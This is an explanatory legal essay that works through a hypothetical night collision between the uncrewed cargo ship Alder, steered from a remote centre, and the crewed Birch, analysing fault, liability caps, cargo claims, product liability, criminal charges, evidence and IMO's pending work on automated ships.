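The Alder is an uncrewed cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage, heading south at night outside any state's territorial sea. Its owner employs the master, who is in a remote operations centre. A separate company runs the centre and employs the remote operator, who is looking after three ships with nobody to relieve her. In trials, operators with three ships had taken up to five minutes to act on an alert. The owner's managers saw those results and accepted the staffing anyway.

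The Birch, a crewed ship with empty holds, is coming straight towards the Alder. Each ship is making 12 knots.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The ships are 3 miles apart, and the Alder's software alerts the operator, who is dealing with another ship |
| 02:03:45 | The last moment to begin a turn with a safe margin passes; the software holds course and speed |
| 02:05:00 | The operator takes over and turns the Alder to port |
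| 02:06:00 | The Birch's officer, who has been watching the Alder's lights and waiting, turns to starboard |
| 02:07:30 | The ships collide |

When two ships meet head-on, COLREG requires both to turn to starboard, and the operator meant to do so. The display for her previous ship kept the bow at the top of the screen. The Alder's chart had north at the top, and the ship was heading south, so its starboard side was on the left of the screen. She dragged the route to the right, into the path of the Birch's turn.

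The collision damages both ships and the Alder's cargo, and injures a seafarer on the Birch. We assume that English law governs the claims unless we mention a treaty or EU law.

### The owner

The rules on fault come from the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910), a treaty signed in Brussels that Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide reproduces in full. The treaty applies when all the ships involved belong to states that are party to it, as they do here. The United States never joined, but its courts have also divided collision damage by degree of fault since 1975.

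If only one ship is at fault, that ship's side pays. If both are at fault, each pays in proportion to its fault, or equally if nobody can establish the proportions. If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, each victim bears its own loss. The Convention also abolishes legal presumptions of fault, so the Birch's owner can't win merely by showing that the Alder had nobody on board.

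Proving fault is easy here, because the Alder turned late and the wrong way. But the Convention refers to the fault of a "vessel" and leaves national law to decide whose mistakes count as the ship's. Under English law, employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, but generally not for the negligence of independent contractors. The Alder's owner employs the master but only hires the company that employs the operator, so it could argue that the company is liable for her mistake.

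Article 5 is the best answer to this argument. It preserves liability when a pilot causes the collision, even if the law required the ship to take that pilot. If an owner is liable for a pilot it had to accept, it has little ground to object to liability for a control centre it chose. British legislation also defines a pilot as any person "not belonging to a ship who has the conduct thereof", which fits an outside company's remote operator fairly well. The owner can reply that the drafters provided for pilots and for no other contractor. But a court would probably reject that reading, because it would let any owner avoid collision liability by outsourcing navigation.

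The Birch's owner may not need this argument. The Alder's managers knew that an operator might take five minutes and that the software allowed less than four. Sending the ship out anyway was arguably negligent, whoever employed the operator.

### The master and the remote operator

The master is responsible for the ship under the MASS Code, but in a civil claim he is liable only for his own negligence. He does not employ the operator, so he is not liable for the operator's mistakes. A claimant would have to show that the master himself was careless, for example by starting the watch when he knew that the operator had no relief.

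The operator owed the Birch a duty of care, and she turned the wrong way. English courts make some allowance for people acting in a sudden emergency. In 1879 the Court of Appeal excused the Bywell Castle for a wrong turn just before it hit the pleasure steamer Princess Alice on the Thames, because the steamer's bad navigation had created the danger. The Alder's owner can't use that defence against the Birch, because the Alder's software and staffing helped create the emergency. The operator has a better claim to it, since she chose neither, but she would still have to explain why she stayed with the other ship for so long after the alert.

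In practice, few claimants would seek money from either individual, because the companies have insurance. The individuals' conduct matters mostly because it can make an employer liable.

### The company running the centre

The company that runs the control centre is liable, as her employer, for any negligence by the operator. It may also have been negligent itself, because it drew up the roster and let her move between displays with different orientations. Hill Dickinson says such companies clearly could be liable for casualties.

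The company and the owner will probably have agreed in advance which of them bears such losses. Hill Dickinson expects contracts to answer some of the questions the conventions leave open. But the Birch's owner did not sign their agreement and can sue them both.

### The software maker

The maker's product held course towards another ship for five minutes after its own alert, and its chart made it easy to turn the wrong way. Under the ordinary law of negligence, the Birch's owner could claim for physical damage if the maker had been careless. The maker would answer that its software gave the alert, that the centre chose the chart setting and that the owner decided how long an operator could take to respond. This defence is good on the roster but weaker on the lack of any automatic response, because a competent designer would expect some alerts to go unanswered.

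Under product liability law, claimants don't have to prove carelessness. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the Alder's system came into use before then, the 1985 directive still applies, and lawyers have long disputed whether software alone is a product under it. An update after that date might bring an older system under the new rules if it changes the product substantially.

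The 2024 directive would do little for most of the victims. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive therefore excludes damage to the Birch and to any company-owned cargo.

The injured seafarer could use it if EU law governs his claim. He would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and he shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can't reduce its liability to him by proving that the operator was also at fault.

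### The flag state

The flag state is the least likely defendant to pay, even though it approved the arrangement, perhaps without asking how long the operator would need to take control. States generally have immunity in foreign courts for acts of government, and certifying ships is usually such an act. UNCLOS requires flag states to exercise effective control over their ships, but they owe that duty to other states, not to shipowners.

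A classification society that inspected the Alder for the flag state is a more realistic defendant. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that immunity did not necessarily protect the Italian society RINA from a suit over a ferry it had certified for Panama. A society without immunity may still not be liable. In 1995 the House of Lords held in *The Nicholas H* that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost after its surveyor let a damaged ship sail.

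If the remote operations centre is in a third country, the flag state needs that country's cooperation to oversee it. IMO's Legal Committee discussed such centres in 2024. According to IMO, the committee identified no legal obstacle to supervising them on the model of the International Safety Management Code, under which flag states already audit shipping companies ashore.

### Dividing the loss

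Suppose a court finds the Alder 75% at fault, for acting late and turning the wrong way, and the Birch 25% at fault, for acting late. The amounts below are in special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund unit that maritime treaties use, worth somewhat more than a US dollar.

| Loss | Amount | Result under the 1910 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the Birch | 8 million | The Alder's owner owes 6 million |
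| Damage to the Alder | 4 million | The Birch's owner owes 1 million |
| The Alder's cargo | 2 million | The Birch's owner owes 0.5 million |
| The seafarer's injury | 1 million | He can claim the full amount from either owner |

The two owners' claims against each other leave a balance of

0.75 × 8 million − 0.25 × 4 million = 5 million SDR

in the Birch's favour.

Under the Convention, each ship at fault is liable for the full amount of death and injury claims, and can recover anything it pays beyond its share from the other. For property damage, each ship is liable only for its own share, even to people who did nothing wrong, so the cargo owners can get no more than 0.5 million from the Birch. Whether they can recover the other 1.5 million from the Alder's owner depends on their contract of carriage.

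If the court could not establish the degrees of fault, for example because of poor records, it would have to divide liability equally. The Alder's owner would then owe 4 million SDR and receive 2 million, so it would pay a net 2 million SDR instead of 5 million.

### Limiting the loss

The owner of the Alder will probably pay less than the full damages, because the *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* (1976) lets shipowners cap their total liability from one incident at an amount based on the ship's size.

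Under the limits in force since 2015 for states that accept the treaty's 1996 protocol, the cap on property claims is 1.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage, plus 604 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000. For the Alder, that comes to

1.51 million + 3,000 × 604 = 3.32 million SDR.

The cap applies to the balance left after the two owners' claims are set off against each other. If the cargo owners also win their 1.5 million, the property claims total 6.5 million against a cap of 3.32 million, and each claimant gets about 51% of its claim. The Birch's owner receives 2.56 million instead of 5 million, and the cargo owners receive 0.77 million. The seafarer is better off, because personal injury has a separate, higher cap of 6.64 million.

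An owner loses the liability cap only if a claimant proves that the loss resulted from the owner's "personal act or omission" and that the owner either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such loss would probably result. The operator's wrong turn does not meet this test because it was not the owner's personal act. The managers' staffing decision comes closer, if they were senior enough for a court to treat it as the company's own. They knew that a late takeover was possible, but it would be much harder to prove they knew that a collision would probably result.

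Governments want the test to be this hard to meet. IMO's Legal Committee agreed on a common interpretation of it in July 2021, according to PortNews' *IMO Legal Committee agrees unified interpretation on limitation of liability* (2021). The resolutions that IMO's Assembly adopted that December describe the right to limit liability as virtually unbreakable, and require more than gross negligence to defeat it. An owner can therefore spend less on operators and still know fairly well the most that a collision will cost it.

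The cap on liability protects a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator, their insurers, and anyone for whose acts the owner is responsible. It is unclear whether the company running a remote control centre counts as the ship's "operator". In 2021, an English appeal court considered this term after the Stema Barge II, an uncrewed barge, dragged its anchor off Dover and damaged a power cable. The court held that working the barge's machinery did not make a company its operator, because an operator must have some higher-level management or control. A company that only steers and monitors a ship might therefore not qualify.

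To cap its liability, the centre would then have to show that the owner was responsible for its acts. If the owner persuades the court that the centre is an independent contractor whose acts are not the owner's responsibility, the centre may face the claims with no cap. The software maker will usually have no cap either, so claimants who can't break the owner's limit have a strong reason to sue these other companies.

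### The cargo claim

The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carrying goods by sea, give the Alder's owner a defence. A carrier is not liable for loss caused by the "neglect, or default of the master, mariner, pilot, or the servants of the carrier" in navigation. If the operator's wrong turn falls under this exception, the cargo owners lose the remaining 1.5 million.

The exception does not require the careless person to be on board. The mistake by the Alder's operator was plainly navigational, and if the carrier had employed her, she would be its servant. But she works for a contractor, so the carrier would have to call her a mariner or a pilot. "Mariner" hardly describes someone in an office. "Pilot" is more promising because of the British definition, although that definition does not control the meaning of an international text. Calling her a pilot could make the owner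 liable to the Birch for her mistake but not to its own customers, a strange result that the law already produces with ordinary pilots.

If software had made the wrong turn by itself, the exception would be hard to apply, because a program is not one of the people it lists. The carrier would instead have to prove that neither it nor its servants or agents were at fault.

The cargo owners would do better to argue that the Alder was unseaworthy. Before and at the beginning of the voyage, the carrier must exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy and to crew and equip it properly. If a breach of that duty caused the loss, the carrier cannot rely on the exception for navigation.

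The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in 2021 to the CMA CGM Libra, a container ship that ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen. A notice had warned that the water outside the marked channel was shallower than the chart showed. The ship's officers had not put the warning in the passage plan or on the chart they were using, and the master left the channel. The owners argued that planning a route was navigation, so the exception covered it, and that they had done their part by providing a competent crew and proper systems. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the defective plan made the ship unseaworthy and that the owners, as the carrier, were responsible for the carelessness of the people to whom they had left the planning.

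The judgment helps the Alder's cargo owners in three ways. A ship can be unseaworthy even if its hull and engines are sound. Calling a mistake navigational does not excuse the carrier if the mistake made the ship unfit before it sailed. And hiring a specialist company to organise the remote watch does not discharge the carrier's duty.

The court applied the long-standing test of whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have fixed it before sending the ship to sea. A prudent owner who knew that the operator might need five minutes, and that the software allowed only 3 minutes 45 seconds, would surely have provided a relief operator or an earlier alert. The Alder's managers knew both facts, so they can't easily claim to have exercised due diligence, and the cargo owners should win on these facts.

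The carrier has two reasonable replies. The first is that the roster was a feature of an office, not of the ship. The Supreme Court accepted that there may be borderline cases in which a judge must first ask whether a defect affects the ship's fitness enough to count. This case does not seem borderline, because the Alder could not navigate safely without its centre. The second reply is that ships often sail with awkward displays that competent people learn to use, and a chart setting that the operator could change in a second may not make a ship unseaworthy.

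The timing of the failure also matters. If a relief operator was on the roster but fell ill three days into the voyage, the ship was properly staffed when it sailed, and the carrier could again rely on the exception for navigation. It also matters whether a software fault was already there when the owner bought the ship. English courts generally do not blame a carrier for a builder's hidden mistakes if the carrier chose a reputable builder and inspected the ship with care, but they do blame it for the negligence of repairers it hires later. A faulty software update looks more like a repair.

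### Criminal charges against the master

Suppose the injured seafarer dies. After a collision on the high seas, article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the accused person's state of nationality to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". If a master ashore counts as such a person, neither the Birch's flag state nor the country where the centre is could try him unless he was its citizen. If the ships had collided in a state's territorial sea, that state could also claim jurisdiction, and he might face charges in a country he had never visited.

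The charges the Alder's master could face depend on national law, and some of it assumes that he is at sea. In Britain, section 58 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes it an offence for a master to endanger a ship, but it covers only what he does "while on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity". On that wording, the Alder's master could not commit the offence from a desk. The British regulations on collisions have no such limit. When a ship breaks COLREG, the owner, the master and whoever is responsible for its conduct at the time each commit an offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Both the master and the operator could therefore be prosecuted for the wrong turn.

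Manslaughter by gross negligence requires much more, including an exceptionally bad breach of the accused's own duty. A master who was in the next room and had no reason to expect trouble should not be convicted of it. One who had asked for a relief operator and been refused also has a good defence to the lesser charge, though a prosecutor may ask why he let the ship sail.

The master is the obvious candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the Code makes him responsible for a ship that he may have had no chance to save. States' treatment of masters is already a problem in shipping. BIMCO's *IMO LEG 114* (2026) reports that delegates at the Legal Committee's April 2026 session discussed the effects of long detention and unclear legal processes on seafarers, particularly masters. In his closing speech to the same meeting, IMO's secretary-general, Dominguez, urged governments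 to end the unfair criminalisation of seafarers (*Legal Committee (LEG 113)*, 2026).

Two years earlier, the committee had finished guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers suspected of crimes, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 111th session (LEG 111), 22-26 April 2024* (2024). They might not cover a master ashore, because the Maritime Labour Convention defines a seafarer as someone who works on board a ship and courts could read the guidelines the same way. A remote master would then face a seafarer's risk of prosecution without the guidelines' protection.

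### Proving who had control

Nobody on the Alder saw anything, so the case will turn on data. Hill Dickinson expects data and audit trails to overtake interviews with the master and crew as evidence. The parties would need the following records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who or what was steering at each moment? | A log of the control mode and the location in control |
| When did the alert reach the operator? | The ship's record of sending it and the centre's record of receiving it |
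| What could she see? | A recording of her screen, including the chart's orientation |
| What did she order, and what did the ship do? | Her commands alongside the rudder angle and heading |
| Was the link working? | Its delay and signal strength throughout |
| Could anyone have helped her? | The roster and the logs of her other two ships |
| What was the software meant to do? | Its version, settings and recent updates |
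| What did the Birch do? | Its voyage data recorder and the tracks of both ships |

The ship's clock and the control centre's clock have to agree. If the ship's is 40 seconds behind, an alert can appear to have taken 40 seconds longer to arrive than it did, and the court may attribute part of the operator's delay to the communications link.

The log of control will show that software was steering until 02:05 and the operator afterwards, but not who was responsible before 02:05, because nobody had accepted the takeover request. The centre's lawyer will say that the software was still in charge of the ship, and the maker's lawyer will say that responsibility passed to the centre when the alert sounded. The concept of operations and the contract between owner and centre should settle this in advance, because the screen recording can't settle it afterwards.

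The 1910 Convention gives claimants two years to sue, but the MASS Code requires ships to keep their logs for only 30 days, so the Birch's owner should demand the data at once. Missing records are damaging because the Convention makes each party bear its own losses when the cause of a collision remains in doubt. A court can still draw conclusions from an owner's failure to keep its logs, since the ban on legal presumptions does not stop a judge from inferring facts from evidence.

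### Whether fault is enough

When the Legal Committee finished reviewing its treaties in 2021, it concluded that they could accommodate automated ships without major adjustments or a new instrument, though some might need interpretation or amendment. The Alder case supports this view. People chose the roster, the alert distance and the chart, and another person turned the ship the wrong way. A court could find fault with several people, but would have difficulty dividing the blame among them.

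In a second version of the case, no alert sounds, and the software turns the Alder to port by itself because it misreads an unusual pattern of lights. The maker tested the software properly, the owner maintained it, and the Birch did nothing wrong. If fault means human carelessness, this collision is an accident, and the Birch's owner bears its own loss of 8 million SDR. The Alder's owner would have paid if a human officer had made the same turn, so the Birch's owner is worse off because a machine was steering.

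Supporters of strict liability would make the owner pay whether or not anyone was careless. Shipping law already does this for some kinds of pollution, usually with compulsory insurance. A treaty with similar rules for hazardous cargo should enter into force in November 2027, according to LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship register. Strict liability would spare the Birch's owner an expensive search through another company's software. It would also give the Alder's owner a reason to buy better software, even where no court would find that owner negligent.

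Strict liability is harder to apply to collisions than to oil spills, however, because both ships are usually moving and often both are at fault. If the Alder's owner had to pay for all the damage, the Birch's officer would have less reason to turn in time. Any strict rule would therefore need to reduce the award to reflect the other ship's fault. It would also need to define which ships it covers, which is difficult because a ship can change its mode of operation several times in one voyage.

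A smaller change would solve most of the problem. Courts could judge the ship's manoeuvre by the standard of a competent officer, whether a person or the automated system chose it, and treat a failure to meet that standard as the fault of the vessel. The 1910 Convention leaves some room for this, since it attributes fault to vessels and covers damage from "the non-observance of the regulations". But judges have always looked for a negligent person, so it would be safer for lawmakers to legislate for this approach than to wait for a court to adopt it.

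Compensation does not settle who deserves blame. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "responsibility gap", in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. The paper describes meaningful human control as the only answer so far. This requires a person who is significantly involved in the system's decisions and has the expertise to evaluate them. Someone who approves decisions under time pressure without being able to assess them does not qualify. Expertise alone is not enough, because experts also tend to give automated advice too much weight.

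The Alder's operator fails this test. She had formal control and the right training, but no time to use either. The managers can still be blamed, because they had months to think about the roster, good evidence that it was unsafe and the power to change it. On a ship that depends on takeovers, when nobody at the console seems responsible, investigators will often find that the people who designed the arrangement are.

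The gap is real in the second version of the collision, where everyone took proper care. Albrecht and colleagues accept that highly autonomous ships may still be justifiable if their owners can clearly show that the ships are safe enough, and that other forms of governance can then replace direct human control. That seems right for cargo ships, because people already accept accidents for which nobody is to blame, as long as somebody pays for them. However, the 1910 Convention does not guarantee that anybody will pay.

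### Where IMO's Legal Committee stands

IMO's Legal Committee has not drafted any liability rules for automated ships. At its 113th session, from 13 to 17 April 2026, it adopted, with minor changes, a revised road map for its work on these ships, according to LISCR. It had also revised the road map in March 2025, after IMO's safety committee changed its own, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112), 24* (2025).

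In April it also declined to set up a working group on automated ships for its next session, because it considered this premature until the safety committee had made more progress on the MASS Code. One view in the debate was that automation must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state, and that any future framework should rest on UNCLOS. This matters most when a centre is abroad, but it does not address who compensates the Birch.

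The committee can move faster when it agrees that a gap exists. At the same session it confirmed that no international regime covers accidents with ship fuels such as ammonia and hydrogen, and it sent the matter to a group that will work between sessions. It has not agreed that there is a gap for automated ships. It still has to consider how a lost or failing link affects liability, a question the joint working group left to it in 2024.

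The safety committee adopted the MASS Code five weeks after the April session, so the stated reason for waiting has largely gone. The Legal Committee can first reconsider the working group at its 114th session, due in 2027. Until it acts, the owner of a ship like the Alder can operate under an international safety code without knowing whether the owner's insurer, contractor or software supplier will pay if the ship makes a wrong turn.
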